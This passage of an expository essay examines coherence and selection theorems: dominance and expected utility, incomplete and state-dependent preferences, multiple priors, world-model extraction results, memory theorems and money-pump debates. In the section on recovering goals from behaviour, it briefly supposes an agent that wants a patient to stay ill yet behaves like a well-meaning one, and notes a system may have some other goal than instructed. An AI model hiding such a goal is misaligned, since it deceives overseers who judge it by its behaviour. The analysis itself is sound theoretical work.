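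One repair statisticians use is to take a limit of priors. If the agent spreads its belief evenly from −K to K, its best estimate approaches the raw reading as K grows. But a limit of optimal rules can still be dominated. Charles Stein showed in the 1950s that when an agent estimates three or more separate quantities at once, another rule dominates reporting the raw readings. Another repair is to allow infinitesimal probabilities, which are positive but smaller than any ordinary positive number. *Admissibility is Bayes optimality with infinitesimals* (2021) proves that, if agents may also choose randomly among rules, every undominated rule is optimal for some prior of this kind that gives each hidden state a positive weight.

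### Finite games with ranked outcomes

Valdes left open whether the conjecture holds for games with a limited number of turns. A limit on turns alone is not enough, because the hidden-number game would take only one turn if the player could name any number in a single move. So suppose that the sets of actions, observations and hidden states are also finite.

A game like this reduces to a single choice among policies. We can write it as a table with a row for each policy and a column for each hidden state, where each entry is the outcome of that policy in that state. The table may be enormous, but whether a policy is dominated, and whether it maximises expected utility, depends only on the table.

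The conjecture is true if the player can rank all the outcomes, perhaps with ties. In economics, this result goes back to *Pure Strategy Dominance* (Börgers 1993). *Revealing Sequential Rationality and Forward Induction* (Guarino 2023) restates Börgers's definitions and proves a more general theorem. For a single choice, a policy is undominated exactly when it maximises expected utility for some utilities that respect the ranking and some prior that gives every hidden state a positive probability. Börgers's own condition also covers priors that rule out some states. It requires only some non-empty set of hidden states on which no single alternative dominates the policy.

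A short, direct proof constructs the utilities and then the prior. Suppose there are m ≥ 2 hidden states. List the outcomes from worst to best, and choose utilities so that each gap between neighboring outcomes is 1/m the size of the gap below it. Given an undominated policy, assign each hidden state the weight 1/d, where d is the utility gap between the outcome the policy reaches there and the next worse one. If the policy reaches the worst outcome there, let d be m times the gap between the two worst outcomes. Dividing the weights by their total gives the prior.

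Compare the policy with any alternative:

- In a state where the alternative does worse, it loses at least the step just below the policy's outcome. Multiplied by the state's weight, that is a loss of at least 1.
- In a state where it does better, it gains at most the sum of all the higher steps. They add up to less than 1/(m − 1) of the step below, so the weighted gain is less than 1/(m − 1).

Since the alternative does not dominate the policy, it can do better somewhere only if it does worse somewhere else. It therefore does better in at most m − 1 states, and its weighted gains add up to less than 1, which is less than its loss. So no alternative has a higher expected utility. ∎

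For example, suppose a hidden card is red or blue, and an agent prefers a pizza to a cookie, a cookie to a carrot, and a carrot to nothing. With two hidden states, each step in utility is half the one before, so the utilities are 0 for nothing, 1 for a carrot, 1.5 for a cookie and 1.75 for a pizza. The agent's policy yields a cookie if the card is red and a carrot if it is blue. The steps just below these outcomes are 0.5 and 1. The weights are their reciprocals, 2 and 1, which give a prior of 2/3 for red and 1/3 for blue. The policy's expected utility is 1.33, compared with 1.17 for a policy that yields a pizza on red and nothing on blue, and 1.25 for one that yields a carrot on red and a pizza on blue.

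The shrinking steps make the agent very cautious, since it has much more to lose from a worse outcome than to gain from a better one. This caution helps because making an agent more risk-averse never turns an undominated option into a dominated one, even when random mixtures are available (Curello, Sinander and Whitmeyer 2025, *The comparative statics of dominance*). The same paper shows that, apart from transformations that make all outcomes equally good, greater risk aversion is the only change to an agent's utilities that guarantees this in every finite problem. In the game with two doors, a coin flip dominates a consolation with a utility of 0.4. If we know only that the consolation is better than nothing and worse than the prize, we can give it a utility of 0.7 instead, and the coin flip no longer dominates it.

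In the proof, the prior depends on which undominated policy we start with, but the utilities do not. *Strategically Simple Mechanisms* (2018) uses a similar method in economics, adjusting an agent's utilities until one utility function works for all its undominated strategies. We may therefore learn nothing about the agent's utilities from its policy in such a game beyond the ranking we started with.

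Guarino's theorem also covers choices made in sequence. An undominated policy can be optimal at every decision point it might reach, given a single utility function and beliefs that follow Bayes's rule wherever the rule applies. Guarino suggests that experimenters could use the theorem to test whether people are rational without first measuring their attitudes to risk.

So the first premise of the argument about AI is true for finite games with ranked outcomes. In these games, an agent that does not act as if it maximised expected utility follows a dominated policy. But if we know only the ranking of outcomes in a single game, every undominated policy fits some prior and some utilities, so learning that an agent maximises expected utility rules out only dominated policies. This does not support the third premise, which is true only if such agents behave predictably.

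### Outcomes the agent cannot rank

The conjecture fails even for tiny games if the player cannot rank some outcomes. Valdes thought the one-turn case followed from Wald's theorem, but that theorem requires a number for every outcome, which a partial ranking doesn't provide.

Suppose you can't rank a day in the mountains against a day at the sea, with or without lunch, but on either trip you would rather have lunch. A hidden coin has landed heads or tails. There are three policies:

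| Policy | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed | mountains, no lunch | sea, no lunch |
| Mountains | mountains with lunch | mountains with lunch |
| Sea | sea with lunch | sea with lunch |

The mountain policy is better than the mixed one on heads. On tails, the mountain policy gives you the mountains with lunch and the mixed policy gives you the sea without lunch, and you can't rank those. So the mountain policy doesn't dominate the mixed policy, and neither does the sea policy.

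For any prior and any utilities in which lunch makes each trip better, the mixed policy fails to maximise expected utility, although nothing dominates it. Its expected utility is an average of the utilities of the two trips without lunch, so it can't be higher than the better of them. That trip with lunch is better still, and it is available whichever way the coin lands.

In larger games, a policy that looks much worse can still be undominated if the agent ranks outcomes only partially. A commenter on *Let's look for coherence theorems* imagined an agent that gathers energy but cannot compare amounts gathered at different times. It might avoid domination by gathering a lot at one moment, even if it gathered very little overall. People separately dispute whether a capable agent would leave such gaps in its preferences.

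### Values that depend on the hidden state

We can justify the mixed policy by letting utilities depend on the hidden state. Suppose any day in the mountains is worth 10 more than any day at the sea if the coin lands heads, and 10 less if it lands tails. Lunch is worth 1 either way. With a fair coin, the mixed policy beats both alternatives.

The same method works for every undominated policy in a finite game, no matter how few outcomes the agent can rank. In each of the m hidden states, the policy's outcome gets a utility of 0, outcomes the agent prefers to it get positive utilities below 1/m, and all others get −1 or less, with every assignment respecting the agent's preferences. If the hidden states are equally probable, an alternative that has a lower utility in even one state loses more there than it can gain in all the others combined. An alternative that never has a lower utility can't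 have a higher one either, because it would then dominate the policy.

Utilities that depend on the state can make up for any change in the prior, so equal probabilities aren't special. If we halve a state's probability and double the utilities in it, that state contributes as much to expected utility as before. An agent that always opens the left door may think the prize is there with probability 0.9 and value it at 1 behind either door. Or it may think the doors equally likely but value the prize at 1.8 on the left and 0.2 on the right. Probability times value is 0.9 on the left and 0.1 on the right in both cases, so no choice between bets on the doors can distinguish them.

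In 1971 Robert Aumann wrote to Savage about a man whose wife is about to have a dangerous operation. The man thinks she has an even chance of surviving, but he would rather win $100 if she survives than if a fair coin lands heads, because he would hardly enjoy the money without her. An observer who assumed that the money is worth the same to him whether or not she survives would conclude that he thinks her survival more likely than not.

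Savage's axioms require the agent to rank outcomes in the same way in every state, but this does not imply that each outcome is worth the same amount in every state. His probabilities are unique only if we adopt the convention that it is. Guarino and Valdes make the same assumption by attaching utilities to outcomes alone. Without it, we cannot infer an agent's beliefs from its choices unless we know its goals from some other source.

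Someone has to decide which differences between outcomes are allowed to matter, as with the toy theorem when the final state recorded the agent's route.

### Agents with more than one prior

An agent may also have no single prior for an observer to find. Suppose it thinks only that the probability that the prize is on the left is between 0.3 and 0.7, and judges each option by its lowest expected utility over that range. Economists have studied such preferences since the 1980s.

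This agent might have to choose between a sure 0.4 and a bet that pays 1 if the prize is on the left. The bet's expected value is 0.3 at worst, so the agent takes the sure 0.4. It also takes the sure 0.4 over a bet that pays 1 if the prize is on the right. An agent with a single prior would make the first choice only if its probability for the left were at most 0.4, and the second only if that probability were at least 0.6. Wald's theorem gives a prior for each choice separately, but no single prior fits both.

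If the agent faces both offers and its winnings add up, it gets 0.8. Taking both bets would have paid 1 wherever the prize was, so its combined policy is dominated. It does worse because it judges the offers one at a time. If it applied its worst-case rule to the two offers together, it would take both bets.

Judging the whole policy in advance is harder when the agent will learn something on the way. *The Price of Relearning* (Yan, 2026) considers an agent whose probability for a hidden state "high" is between 0.3 and 0.7. A signal that is correct 80% of the time then indicates "high". Applying Bayes's rule to every prior in the range gives a new range of 0.63 to 0.90. The agent can take a safe option worth 0.3 or a risky one worth 1 if the state is high and −1 if it is low. The risky option's lowest expected value over the new range is 0.26, so the agent takes the safe option.

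Many systems that make decisions from data update their best estimate, here from 0.5 to 0.8, and build a new range around it instead of carrying the old range forward. If the new range is 0.7 to 0.9, the risky option is worth 0.4 at worst, and the agent takes it.

Neither choice is dominated, but an agent that foresees its own change of range can end up with a dominated policy. Suppose it will take the risk after a favourable signal and play safe after an unfavourable one. Under the original range, this plan is worth 0.286 at worst, less than the 0.3 from always playing safe. The agent would therefore pay 0.01 beforehand to remove the risky option. It would end up with 0.29 for certain, when it could have had 0.3 by not paying and then playing safe.

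The two ways of updating affect the width of the range differently. Under Bayes's rule, a signal multiplies the odds of every prior by the same factor, so the highest odds in the range remain about 5.4 times the lowest. In the rebuilt range, they are only about 3.9 times the lowest. Yan proves that this conflict is hard to avoid. If the possible evidence is varied enough and can be arbitrarily weak, a rebuilding rule that varies smoothly with the estimate cannot both agree with Bayes's rule every time and narrow the range to a single point, unless the agent started with only one prior.

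## What low regret forces an agent to represent

The beliefs that Wald's and Savage's theorems attribute to an agent can be false. An agent that always opens the left door acts as if the prize were probably there, even if the prize is always on the right. Other theorems assume that the agent has low *regret*, where regret is the shortfall of a policy from the best achievable result. If an agent has low regret on enough different tasks, an observer can work out from its behaviour how the world really works, so its policy must contain that information.

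In 2021 Wentworth proposed a research programme on results of this kind, which he called *selection theorems*. Evolution, AI training and competition between firms all tend to keep agents that perform well, and a selection theorem is a result about the structure those agents must have. Wentworth counted coherence theorems as early examples, but thought their hidden assumptions fitted real agents badly, especially humans. He wanted theorems that would show what kind of thing a goal or a world model is without assuming the answer.

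### The good regulator theorem

The best-known older result is about control. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) claimed that any regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible must match the structure of the system it regulates. According to *A straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem*, their paper has more than 1,700 citations, although people still dispute whether it proves the claim.

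Conant and Ashby proved something much weaker. A regulator sees the state of a system and chooses a response, and the two together determine an outcome. The regulator is good if the outcome is as predictable as possible. They proved that the simplest of the best regulators do not randomise, so they always give the same response to the same state. Conant and Ashby called this rule for responding to states a model of the system.

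Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, object that the rule may give the same response to every state. For example, if a machine has an off switch that always works, a regulator that presses it whatever the machine is doing gets a perfectly predictable outcome, and by the theorem's standard that regulator is a model of the machine. Thobani (2024), in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, objects more generally that this definition covers systems that use no internal model, so the theorem is no evidence that good agents need one.

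To get a stronger conclusion, we have to test the agent on enough tasks that no fixed response does well at all of them.

### Finding where the agent switches

In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) test an agent by changing its world. The agent makes one decision, and its payoff depends on that decision and on facts about the world that it may see only in part. A causal graph describes this world, with an arrow from each fact to the facts it directly influences, and a table gives the probability of each fact given its direct causes. An experimenter intervenes, for example by fixing one of the facts or hiding an observation, then tells the agent what has changed and records its decision.

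Levine illustrates the method with an agent that chooses between two treatments when a hidden variable determines which one works. To put numbers on it, suppose a disease has two variants that look the same. Drug A can cure only variant 1, drug B can cure only variant 2, and the agent wants to cure the patient. The experimenter arranges for the patient to have variant 1 with probability α and variant 2 otherwise. The agent chooses B when α is small and A when it is large. If it switches at α = 0.4, the two drugs must be equally good there:

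0.4 × (A's cure rate) = 0.6 × (B's cure rate).

A's cure rate is therefore 1.5 times B's. If B cures 60% of patients with variant 2, A must cure 90% of patients with variant 1.

In the theorem itself, we know the payoffs and infer the probabilities of the hidden facts. Suppose we know both cure rates but not p, the natural frequency of variant 1. The experimenter gives the patient variant 1 with probability α and otherwise does not intervene. The agent should still switch when the total chance of variant 1 reaches 0.4. If it switches at α = 0.25, then 0.25 + 0.75p = 0.4, so p is 20%.

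An imperfect agent gives a less exact estimate of p. If its cure rate may fall up to 3 percentage points below the optimum, it can switch at any α from 0.225 to 0.275, and the estimate of p can range from about 17% to 23%. Halving the permitted shortfall roughly halves the possible error.

Richens and Everitt repeat this method for every probability to prove that, for almost all decision problems of this type, an agent's optimal choices under all mixtures of interventions determine the causal graph and all the probabilities for the variables that influence its payoff. The exceptions are finely balanced cases, such as a cause that changes how much the payoff varies but not its average. If the agent has regret of at most δ, the errors in the recovered probabilities grow in proportion to δ while δ is small, and some weak causal links may be impossible to detect. Conversely, anyone with an approximately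 correct causal model can use it to find policies with small regret.

The model has to be causal because the agent must make good decisions under interventions. Suppose a doctor uses a rash to judge whether a patient has an infection. The records might fit equally well whether the infection causes the rash or the broken skin lets the infection in. But removing the rash with a cream lowers the risk of infection only in the second case. A doctor who makes good decisions both with and without the cream must therefore know which one causes the other.

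This is a demanding condition, because the agent has to cope with interventions on every relevant variable, including ones it can't see. The theorem also requires that the agent's decision doesn't change the facts that determine its payoff. That is true of diagnosis and prediction, but not of an MDP, where each action affects the next state. Richens and Everitt adopted this restriction to simplify the proofs and expect that it can be removed.

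### Goals with many steps

The 2025 paper by Richens and colleagues covers agents whose actions do change the environment, and it varies the goal instead of the environment. The environment is a finite MDP without rewards, in which every state can be reached from every other. The agent sees the state, does not randomise, and receives a goal of up to n steps or a choice between several such goals. It may often fail, since the theorem requires only that its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

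An agent has a lever that works 30% of the time. Its goal is to pull the lever 100 times and have it work either at most k times or more than k times. Its first action commits it to one of these outcomes. It can't influence the lever, so it should choose the more likely outcome. A perfect agent chooses "more than k" when k is 29 and "at most k" when k is 30. By varying k, an observer can find where the agent switches and conclude that the lever works about 30% of the time.

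If an action leads from one state to another with probability p, the error in the observer's estimate of p is at most

√(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For p = 0.3 and n = 101, this is 0.065 for a perfect agent, 0.09 for one that succeeds half as often as it could, and 0.2 for one that succeeds a tenth as often. For any δ below 1, the error shrinks to zero in proportion to 1/√n as the goals get longer. Even an agent that usually fails must know this much, because it still has to avoid committing to very unlikely outcomes. For example, the chance that the lever works at most 10 times in 100 is less than one in half a million, so an agent that commits to this will almost never succeed.

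The bound is less informative for rare events. If p is 0.001, the bound for a perfect agent with n = 101 is about 0.0045, more than four times p. Such an agent may not know whether an event happens one time in a thousand or never. Similarly, small errors in the earlier tests left an agent's attitude to rare outcomes almost unconstrained.

When n = 1, the theorem gives no useful bound on the transition probabilities. The authors prove that no useful bound can be derived from the agent's policy in this case, even if the agent is perfect at every goal about the next state. The agent needs a model only when it has to plan over several steps.

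Richens and colleagues tested the method on a random world with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on records of random wandering, and agents trained on longer records could handle longer goals. Every agent failed completely at some goals of every length, so the theorem's bound did not apply. The average error in the extracted model still fell roughly as 1/√n, as long as the agent did well on average.

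They contrast their theorem with Savage's. One can fit beliefs and utilities even to an agent that acts completely at random, so a fit doesn't show that the agent has learned anything about its world. Their method recovers the true probabilities because it assumes that the agent succeeds in the real world. If we assume only that the agent nearly always does well by its own model, the same calculation recovers that model, whether or not it is correct. This assumes much less than Savage, who requires the agent to rank every conceivable act, but it presupposes that the agent has a model.

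An agent that can achieve any goal in one world may know less than an agent that can adapt when that world changes. If two dials on a machine always move together, the transition probabilities don't show which dial moves the other. An agent can plan perfectly without knowing this as long as nobody disconnects one of the dials.

### Agents that randomise or cannot see the state

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the result to agents that randomise. An agent that tosses a coin to decide between "at most k" and "more than k" succeeds half the time whatever the odds, which is always at least half the best possible chance. It reveals nothing about the lever. Cifuentes therefore requires δ to be less than 1/2. The error still shrinks as 1/√n, but the main term in the bound is now

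√(2p(1 − p)L / n), where L = log(2(1 − δ)/(1 − 2δ)),

with n as the number of pulls. L is about 1 when δ is 0.2 and about 4 when δ is 0.49, and it grows without limit as δ approaches 1/2.

Cifuentes also proves that the bound holds when the agent can't see the whole state, even if every state looks the same to it. The goals have no deadline, so an agent that acts at random will eventually pull the lever 100 times, even if it never knows where the lever is. Only the first decision matters, so the agent has to know the odds but doesn't have to keep track of its surroundings.

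The goals also refer to the true states, so the agent can achieve a goal without noticing. Cifuentes points out that if goals referred to observations instead, an agent to which everything looked the same could be optimal without knowing any of the probabilities. A penalty for slowness might also make the theorem false.

Simpler goals can give more precise estimates. We can offer the agent a choice between one success and a run of failures, instead of counting how often the lever works in 100 pulls. With p = 0.3, a run of three failures has a probability of 0.343 and a run of four has a probability of 0.240. A perfect agent therefore chooses three failures over one success, but one success over four failures. From these two choices, we can infer that p is between about 0.275 and 0.318. With longer runs, the error for an agent that doesn't randomise shrinks as (log n)/n, which is faster than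 1/√n.

### What a wrong bet costs

In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) concludes that an agent needs a memory, which none of the results above show. The proof reduces prediction to betting. The agent has some history of observations and actions, and an examiner sets it a *test*, which specifies a sequence of actions and an event, such as "the light is green after both actions". The agent bets for or against the event, and its bet has no effect on the world. The actions then take place, and the agent succeeds if its bet was right.

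Let p be the probability of the event given the history, and let m be its distance from 1/2, which Nayebi calls the margin. The better bet succeeds with probability ½ + m and the worse one with probability ½ − m. If the agent makes the worse bet with probability w, its chance of success is ½ + m − 2mw. Nayebi measures regret as a share of the best possible chance, so

regret = 1 − (½ + m − 2mw) / (½ + m) = w × 4m / (1 + 2m).

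For example, suppose the event has a probability of 0.8, so m is 0.3, and the agent bets against it one time in ten. The agent succeeds with probability 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74, whereas always betting on the event would succeed with probability 0.8. Its regret is therefore 1 − 0.74/0.8 = 0.075, which matches the formula's 0.1 × 1.2/1.6. An observer who knew that the regret was 0.075 could work backwards to find that the agent makes the wrong bet 10% of the time.

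If the event has a probability of 0.51, the agent can make the wrong bet every time with a regret of only about 0.04. We can therefore infer how a low-regret agent bets only when one outcome is clearly more likely than the other.

Nayebi's theorems assume a limit only on average regret, over a range of histories and tests, whereas the proofs by Richens and Cifuentes assume a limit on the regret for every goal they use. Suppose the average regret is 0.03 and half of the tests have a margin m of at least 0.3. At m = 0.3, 4m/(1 + 2m) is 0.75, so the agent makes the wrong bet on those tests at most 0.03/(0.5 × 0.75) = 8% of the time on average.

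The weaker assumption leads to a weaker result. When the agent sees the whole state, Nayebi recovers the transition probabilities from the same kind of lever goals, but the bound on the average error has two main parts. One shrinks as 1/√n. The other is proportional to the average regret and does not shrink with longer goals, because an agent can stay within the allowed average regret while getting a whole block of values of k wrong.

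Even perfect knowledge of these probabilities would not always tell an agent what would have happened if it had acted differently. Suppose there are two buttons, and each works half the time. A hidden coin might decide whether both buttons work or neither does. Then if you press one and it fails, the other would have failed too. Or the coin might decide which one of the two works, and then the other would have worked. The two worlds give the same probabilities for every action, so an agent can act perfectly in both without knowing which it is in.

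### Why the agent needs a memory

Suppose the agent in the two-door example sees the sign, which is right 80% of the time, then walks into a room where nothing shows which way the sign pointed, and bets on which door hides the prize. If its memory state is the same after both signs, it must bet on the left door with the same probability q in both cases. It then makes the wrong bet with probability 1 − q after a left sign and q after a right sign. These probabilities average to 1/2 for any q, so the agent's regret is ½ × 0.75 = 0.375.

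Nayebi's memory theorem generalises this. Take pairs of histories that end with the same observation, and tests for which the right bet differs between the two histories, with a margin of at least γ in both. Let A be the probability that a randomly chosen pair and test are of this kind and that the agent's memory fails to distinguish the two histories. The average regret over the pairs is then at least

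A × ½ × 4γ / (1 + 2γ).

If the agent confuses the signs this way in a fifth of cases, its average regret is at least 0.2 × 0.375 = 0.075. An agent with lower regret must confuse them less often. Its memory must preserve the differences in belief that would change a confident bet, though the agent needn't calculate a belief state.

An agent can store what it needs in the world, as with the lamp that recorded which door hid the prize. The theorem therefore requires the histories to end with the same observation, and it applies only to information the agent can't look up.

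Nayebi draws broader conclusions from this result and gives some of them names that suggest more than the mathematics proves. If the tests fall into several groups, memory must preserve the relevant distinctions within each group. Nayebi calls this "informational modularity", though a single memory without separate modules could preserve them all. If conditions change in a way that reverses the right bet, memory must register the change. Nayebi compares such a memory to an emotion, but this analogy is not part of the proof.

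Another corollary shows that two agents whose regret approaches zero on the same tests must divide histories into the same groups, though they may label the groups differently. This holds only if neither agent remembers more than what it needs for the confident bets, and real agents probably remember much more.

### Fair bets and threshold bets

Even if an agent always makes the best bet, its bets don't show how confident it is. Suppose a light will turn green or red and then stay that colour forever. In one world it turns green with probability 0.6, and in another with probability 0.9. In both worlds, the best bet on any event is "yes" if the event would happen with the light green, and "no" otherwise. An agent that always makes the best bet therefore bets the same way in both worlds.

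A history's *predictive state* is the list of probabilities it gives to all the tests. The example, which follows Nayebi's proof, shows that even perfect answers to fair bets do not generally determine this state. The answers indicate only which side of 1/2 each probability is on, not how far it is from 1/2.

The remedy is to offer the agent a choice between betting on the event and entering a lottery with a known chance λ of winning, and to vary λ, much as Savage did with coin flips. If the agent has low regret, the probability inferred from its choices must also be close to the true probability.

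Take ten lotteries, with chances of 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95, and an event with a probability of 0.72. A perfect agent prefers the event to the seven lotteries up to 0.65 and prefers the other three lotteries to the event. The observer's estimate is the share of lotteries that the agent turns down, which is 0.7. If the agent randomises, its probabilities of choosing the event take the place of yes-or-no answers. With K lotteries and an average regret of r, the average squared error of the estimates is at most

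2r + 1/(4K²).

With ten lotteries and a perfect agent, this is 0.0025, which corresponds to a typical error of 0.05. An average regret of just 1% raises the typical error to as much as 0.15, and more lotteries would barely reduce it. With a single lottery at λ = 1/2, the bound is uninformative because it allows an error of 0.5.

### A model that may not be anywhere in particular

All these theorems assume that an observer can question the policy at will, and they show that the observer can calculate a model from the answers. Richens and colleagues say that this does not show that the agent uses the model to plan. A huge table listing the right first action for every goal would pass all of their tests, even though the transition probabilities are not written in it. Nayebi's memory theorem does show that something inside the agent must differ after the two signs, but not what differs.

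Other researchers look for models by searching a neural network's internal activity for signals that correspond to states of the world. This can find knowledge that the agent fails to use well, which the behavioural method may miss. But researchers have to fit the search to each network, and it may be unclear whether the model was in the network or in the tool used to read it.

The observer also chooses the concepts used in the extracted model. In the two-treatments example, the experimenter has to know that the disease has variants before intervening on them. Levine asks whether a very different mind might divide the world into concepts we couldn't translate into ours.

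The agents in these theorems are also unusually versatile. They have to do well under many interventions, goals or bets, though not under all the ones the theorems mention. The 2025 proof, for example, uses only n of a vastly larger number of possible goals to estimate each probability. If an agent does one job well in one setting, these theorems don't imply that it has a model of anything else. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem is about an agent with a single unknown goal, and none of these results applies to such an agent without further assumptions.

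### Why behaviour cannot reveal both the goal and the model

Richens and colleagues point out that selection theorems of this type, inverse reinforcement learning and planning each start with two of three things (the goal, the world model and the policy) and recover the third. In the selection theorems, an examiner sets the agent's goal, or knows its payoffs, and uses the agent's choices to find out what it knows about the world. Inverse reinforcement learning uses the world model and the agent's choices to find the goal. Planning uses the goal and the world model to work out what to do.

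If we know only the policy, we can't recover the other two. For example, the agent that switches drugs when variant 1 has a probability of 0.4 may value all cures equally and think drug A works 1.5 times as well on its variant as drug B does on the other. Or it may think the drugs work equally well and care 1.5 times as much about curing patients with variant 1. We can't tell which from its choices between the drugs, and the same problem arises when utilities depend on the hidden state.

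A more disturbing possibility is that the agent wants the patient to stay ill but is wrong about which drug cures which variant. It gives drug A when variant 1 is likely because it thinks only drug B could cure that variant. Until someone corrects its mistake, it cures exactly as many patients as the well-meaning agent.

In 2018 Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann gave a general argument of this kind. They divided an agent into a goal and a planner that turns goals into behaviour, and noted that many combinations produce the same policy. For example, a perfect planner with some goal behaves the same way as a planner that always does the worst thing for the opposite goal. They also showed that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't rule out the absurd combinations, because some of them are about as simple as any.

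So a theorem that derives both goals and beliefs from behaviour needs a further assumption or convention. Savage adds a convention about utilities, and the theorems in this section assume that the agent is good at achieving a known goal. This assumption may be reasonable for an AI system that follows instructions, since we know what we asked for and can check whether it happened. It is less helpful if we worry that the system has some other goal.

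Even with a known goal, nobody has worked out how much evidence the method needs. Richens and Everitt assume that the observer can query the policy without limit and see its exact output. When a real system randomises, each query yields only one action. If the agent chooses drug A 55% of the time near its switch point, it takes about 400 trials to distinguish this from a coin toss with reasonable confidence.

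Levine lists an open problem for mathematicians in which all variables have two values, the utility is known, and the agent's regret is at most δ under every local intervention. The problem is to find how many experiments would determine the causal graph, and the probabilities to within a given error, and how that number depends on δ. He suggests starting with two-variable worlds, where one can calculate exactly which models fit the agent's behaviour.

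## Agents that cannot rank every pair of outcomes

Suppose someone offers you either a Fabergé egg or your long-lost wedding album, and you don't prefer one to the other. If you were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make you prefer it, just as adding a dollar to one of two equal piles of cash would make you prefer that pile. But you might still have no preference between the album and the egg plus a dollar, even though you prefer the egg plus a dollar to the egg alone. Thornley, who gives this example, calls a lack of preference that survives a small improvement to either option a *preferential gap*. The completeness axiom allows indifference but rules out preferential gaps.

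A gap need not be unlimited. You would probably take the album and $10,000 over the egg.

Repeated choices can show that you have a gap in your preferences, but a single choice can't, because if you have to choose, you will take something, perhaps arbitrarily. Suppose you sometimes take the egg over the album, and sometimes take the album over the egg plus a dollar, but always take the egg plus a dollar over the egg alone. Indifference can't explain this, so an observer who assumes completeness will conclude that you make mistakes. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) makes this point about the people who compare pairs of chatbot answers to help train AI systems. Raters who must pick a winner when they can't rank the answers may reverse themselves later, and a machine that learns from their choices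 will treat them as imperfectly rational.

### The money pump for completeness

The philosopher Ruth Chang suggested a money pump against gaps in 1997, and Johan Gustafsson discussed it in a 2022 book on money pumps. You start with the egg and face up to two choices, or nodes:

- At node 1, you can keep the egg, which ends the game, or give it up and go on to node 2.
- At node 2, you can take the album, or take the egg back and pay a dollar.

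You prefer the egg to the egg less a dollar, but you cannot rank the album against either. Your preferences allow you to give up the egg, since you might get the album, and then to take the egg back for a dollar. You would have paid a dollar for the egg you started with, even though you knew about both choices in advance.

Your preferences allow this loss but don't require it. You can avoid it by following Thornley's policy of never taking an option you like less than one you have already turned down. After giving up the egg, you would refuse the egg minus a dollar and take the album.

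Thornley proves that the policy never requires an agent to act against its preferences if the agent's strict preferences are transitive, it knows in advance what it will be offered, and it can predict its later choices and take them into account. Suppose the agent turns down A at node 1 and then has to choose between B and C. The policy conflicts with the agent's preferences only if it forbids the option the agent prefers. Say the agent prefers B to C, but the policy forbids B because the agent prefers A to B. By transitivity, the agent also prefers A to C. Both options at node 2 are therefore worse than A, and an agent that foresaw this would not have turned down A. The same reasoning works with more options and more nodes.

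If the agent lacks foresight, it may end up with a loss, but Thornley would blame its ignorance and not its preferences.

Gustafsson argues that rational preferences should not even permit a foreseeable sure loss. He also holds that what it is rational to choose at a node depends only on what the agent can still reach from there. On that principle, the egg you gave up is irrelevant at node 2, and you may take either option. The principle is attractive because without it, an agent with circular preferences could also escape its money pump by making a plan and sticking to it. But that agent would have to act against a strict preference at some point, whereas an agent with gaps uses its plan only to choose between options it can't rank. This seems a good enough reason to treat the two cases differently, at least when predicting what a capable machine will do, since it could easily remember what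 it has turned down.

### Cycles and transitivity

Yudkowsky proposed a repair in reply to Thornley's 2023 post. He would charge an agent with circular preferences a penny for each swap. Where an agent had no preference, he would swap its goods in whichever direction helped complete a circle, and he didn't expect it to object. He concluded that adding Wald's complete class theorem gives at least one coherence theorem.

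Thornley answered that an agent with gaps may well object, because his policy requires it to. He added that the pump rules out only cycles, while expected utility requires transitivity. For example, an agent might prefer A to B and B to C but have a gap between A and C, which makes its preferences intransitive without creating a cycle.

If the agent were indifferent between A and C, it would be easy to exploit. Starting with C, it would pay a dollar to switch to B and another to switch to A, then accept a dollar to switch back to C, ending up where it started but a dollar poorer. An agent with a gap between A and C might refuse that last trade. A commenter suggested a different money pump, which offers the agent A or C at the start and then sells upgrades from C to B and from B to A for a penny each. Thornley replied that an agent with foresight would see that choosing C leads to having A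 minus two pennies, so it would choose A at the start.

The commenter then charged a penny for choosing A at the start. The agent pays it to avoid having more options, although it might have taken C for nothing if nobody had offered the upgrades. Thornley agreed that this looks irrational but denied that the choice is dominated, since the agent never ends up with something it likes less than another available outcome. He also conceded that real AI systems may not know their trades in advance, in which case the pump seems to work. The case for transitivity is therefore stronger than the case for completeness.

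Yudkowsky remained unimpressed. He said that a rock has no preferences and so can't be dominated either, and he asked for a concrete example of a capable agent that was incoherent but not dominated. Thornley described such an agent's preferences but not its behaviour. The toy theorem makes it easy to give an example of such behaviour.

### The policy in the toy model

An agent has one move and three possible starting points, each offering a choice between two outcomes. It takes the egg over the album, the album over the egg plus a dollar, and the egg plus a dollar over the egg alone. These choices fit a set of values only if the egg is worth at least as much as the album, the album at least as much as the egg plus a dollar, and the egg plus a dollar at least as much as the egg, so all three must have the same value. For any other values, some policy dominates this one.

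However, the agent's only strict preference is for the egg plus a dollar over the egg. By its own ranking, it never ends with something worse than it could have had, whichever of the three starting points it begins from. The policy counts as dominated under the theorem because the theorem uses a single numerical scale for all outcomes.

Thornley's policy also needs memory. Suppose an agent holds the album, has one move left, and can swap it for the egg less a dollar. Under the policy, it must refuse if it gave up the egg to get the album, since the swap would leave it a dollar worse off than it started, but it may accept if it had the album from the beginning. In the toy theorem, the state is "album" in both cases and the agent has no other memory, so it must do the same thing in both. It can avoid the loss by always refusing, but then it acts like an agent that prefers the album.

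If the state also recorded what the agent had held and refused, the agent could follow the policy, but different paths would no longer lead to the same state and the theorem would not rule out any behavior.

A footnote in *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* suggests a way out, which is to give the agent a memory separate from the state. Its choices can then depend on the past while the values still belong to eggs and albums. The arrows work as before, but they give equal value to any two outcomes the agent cannot rank. If the agent still cannot rank them after a dollar is added to one, the dollar is assigned a value of zero.

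Wentworth and Thornley disagree on this point. Wentworth and Lorell hold that coherence is about revealed preferences. They argue that an agent has these even if it also has preferences in some other sense, and that coherence arguments apply to them. That is correct, and the revealed preferences of the agent with three starting points are circular. But this circularity shows only that no single utility function fits them, which Thornley never denied. It doesn't show that the agent has wasted anything unless we already measure waste with a single utility function.

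### Sets of utility functions

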